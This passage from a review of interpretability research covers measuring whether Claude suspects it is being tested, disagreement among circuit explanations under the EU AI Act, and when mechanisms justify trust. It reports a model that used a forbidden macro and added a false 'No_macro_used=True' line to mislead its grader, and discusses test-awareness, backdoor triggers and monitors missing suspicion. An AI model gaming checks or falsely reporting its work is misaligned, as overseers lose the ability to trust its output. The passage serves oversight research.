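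The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its text. The procedure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

These rates alone are weak evidence. With only 50 coding sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The rule also magnifies small errors: if the judge wrongly accepted one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed how likely Claude was to suspect a test:

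- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was generally higher on evaluations.
- They steered Claude with a direction made by comparing a prompt about being tested with a similar prompt that didn't mention it. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

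Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents exam-style formatting or an artificial-sounding prompt would differ in the same way without being a belief about a test. The objection is strong against the comparison with real use and against the rewritten prompts, because both change the style of the text. It is weaker against the steering result, because the steering direction came from prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing. But steering shows only that the descriptions change when researchers add the idea of a test, not that the idea was already present.

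A further control could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could lay out real user requests like exams and disguise evaluations as ordinary requests, while leaving clues that reveal what they are. If the descriptions depended on the layout but not on the clues, "Claude suspects a test" would be the wrong description.

The measure could be useful even then. If one evaluation produces many more mentions of tests than another, its designer has a reason to make it more realistic, whether Claude believes it is in a test or merely represents the prompt as artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for such comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

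A decision can depend on the doubtful part of a description, as in a case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. NLA descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead the grader. An overseer can reject the work without an NLA, because the macro and the false line are visible in the code. But recording an attempt to deceive requires evidence about the model's purpose, which the code alone doesn't settle.

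### When the descriptions mention nothing

If no description mentions a test, an overseer might conclude that the model did not suspect it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators in particular may treat a missing explanation as proof of innocence.

Claude can be suspicious even when the descriptions don't mention it. One reason is that sampling can miss the relevant tokens. If signs of suspicion appear at 50 tokens in a response of 5,000, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time. The descriptions can also miss suspicion that Claude states outright. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude voiced its suspicion in writing, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention it.

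An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on), which may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. For the hints that NLA descriptions had failed to mention, Denamganaï also tried two other methods of turning activations into text, but these revealed little about the hints' effects either. More generally, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

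A flag can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model suspects a test in half of all transcripts, and that the procedure flags 30% of those and 4% of the rest. A flag raises the probability of suspicion from 50% to 88%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 42%. An overseer who wants to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that the model did not suspect a test needs to know how often the procedure detects suspicion in transcripts where it is known to be present.

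### Two auditors, one model

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. According to *Explanation Multiplicity*, the documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system", and people affected by certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". A company might try to meet these duties by filing a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour. Earlier research had shown that many incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, measures how much that matters when two competent analysts examine the same system with the same software.

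The study examined a single task, in which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To find the circuit behind this, an analyst has to choose how to search, how to remove parts of the model, what to put in their place, how to score the result, how strict a threshold to set, and which prompts to use. The study took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

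A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file, naming the layers mainly responsible and the rough size of the circuit. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and 41% of the combinations led to it. The next most common, at 28%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

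| Comparison | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73% |
| Both analysts use the same scoring metric | 59% |
| Statements name only the layers | 57% |
| Statements name only the layers, and the circuits are equally large | 27% |
| The same, for random circuits | 38% |

The last two rows show that random circuits of the same size disagree more often, so the search does find something real. But a company that filed one of these statements would have no good reason to expect a second analyst to confirm it.

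*Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by comparing which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of the prompts, but their overall accuracies would produce nearly all of that agreement by chance, so they weren't doing the same job in different places. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, did find interchangeable circuits for a copying task.

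The study is limited to one small model and one task, and over half of the combinations produced no circuit. The statements it tested also concern only location and size. Two analysts who disagree about the layers might still agree that the model "picks the name that has appeared only once", a description that would be more useful to a regulator. The results are therefore a reason to distrust filings about where a behaviour happens, but they don't show whether analysts would agree about how it happens.

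*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that anyone who files such a claim should list the defensible choices of analysis, with a published source for each, and report what share of them support the claim. A regulator could then require a share of 80% or 95% without deciding which analysis is correct. None of the statements in the study reached 80%. The rule would expose fragile claims, but a company could raise its share by listing fewer choices, so the regulator would have to check the list. A regulator could instead prescribe one method for everybody. Analysts would then agree more often, but their agreement would be no evidence that the method finds the true mechanism.

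### From a sound mechanism to trust

Circuits are hard to establish, but test results alone may not be enough for an overseer, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual case may know that it scored 95% on a medical benchmark, but still needs to know whether this case resembles those the model got right. That may depend on the disease the doctor is trying to identify. A mechanism that stays the same from case to case could provide evidence that past successes can't.

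Queloz and Beckmann discuss a diagnosis by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances". An attribution graph suggested that Claude first represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. This result supports trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of patient. For broader trust, Queloz and Beckmann look to general procedures, such as the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B uses both for plain sums and for sums involving months, weekdays and hours.

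They argue that such a circuit justifies relying on untested inputs if it meets certain conditions within a stated range of cases:

1. It is sound, meaning that its internal states and steps match the facts and relationships that matter for the task.
2. It becomes active on the case in question.
3. The model applies it correctly. In one small model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, researchers recovered an accurate street map, but on long or unusual routes the model lost track of the taxi's position on it.
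4. It controls the output. Language models can contain a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other parts of the model may outweigh it when the premises are implausible.

These conditions let people test the claim that a model should be trusted because it has a general addition circuit. They also show that finding a circuit establishes little by itself. Llama can compute a sum correctly and then convert it into the wrong month, so its addition circuit is a reason to trust the sum but not the final answer.

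A monitor that checks whether a known circuit is active could help an overseer choose which answers to check. Queloz and Beckmann warn that an inactive circuit doesn't necessarily mean the answer is unsound, because models often have several circuits that can do the same task. The monitor is still useful if ordinary testing shows that the model is less accurate when the circuit is inactive, because the overseer can then check those answers by hand, as with the foreign currencies.

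### A true account of the model, not of the world

People also use explanations of models to learn about the world. A biologist might train a model to predict a disease, find out which measurements it relies on, and conclude that those measurements reveal the cause. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces those outcomes.

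The clock and pizza networks support this argument. Both always add correctly, but faithful descriptions of them reveal different structures for computing the same sums. A faithful description of a reliable model can therefore explain how the model works without explaining how its subject works, and neither of these descriptions explains how people add.

Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but a hypothesis worth pursuing still needs some support from outside the model, such as existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems, or the possibility of an experiment on the phenomenon itself. This limits the case for trust based on mechanism, because Queloz and Beckmann's first condition requires a circuit to match the important relationships in its subject. Doctors can check Claude's internal reasoning about preeclampsia because they already know the disease's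 symptoms, but when a model is meant to discover something unknown, there is nothing yet to compare its circuit with.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Oh and Jin agree that reliability can be enough for prediction. Suppose a model accurately predicts lung cancer from photographs of people's hands, and a faithful description shows that it relies on yellow stains on the fingers. A clinic could use the model to decide whom to screen. But smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, so removing the stains would not prevent the cancer.
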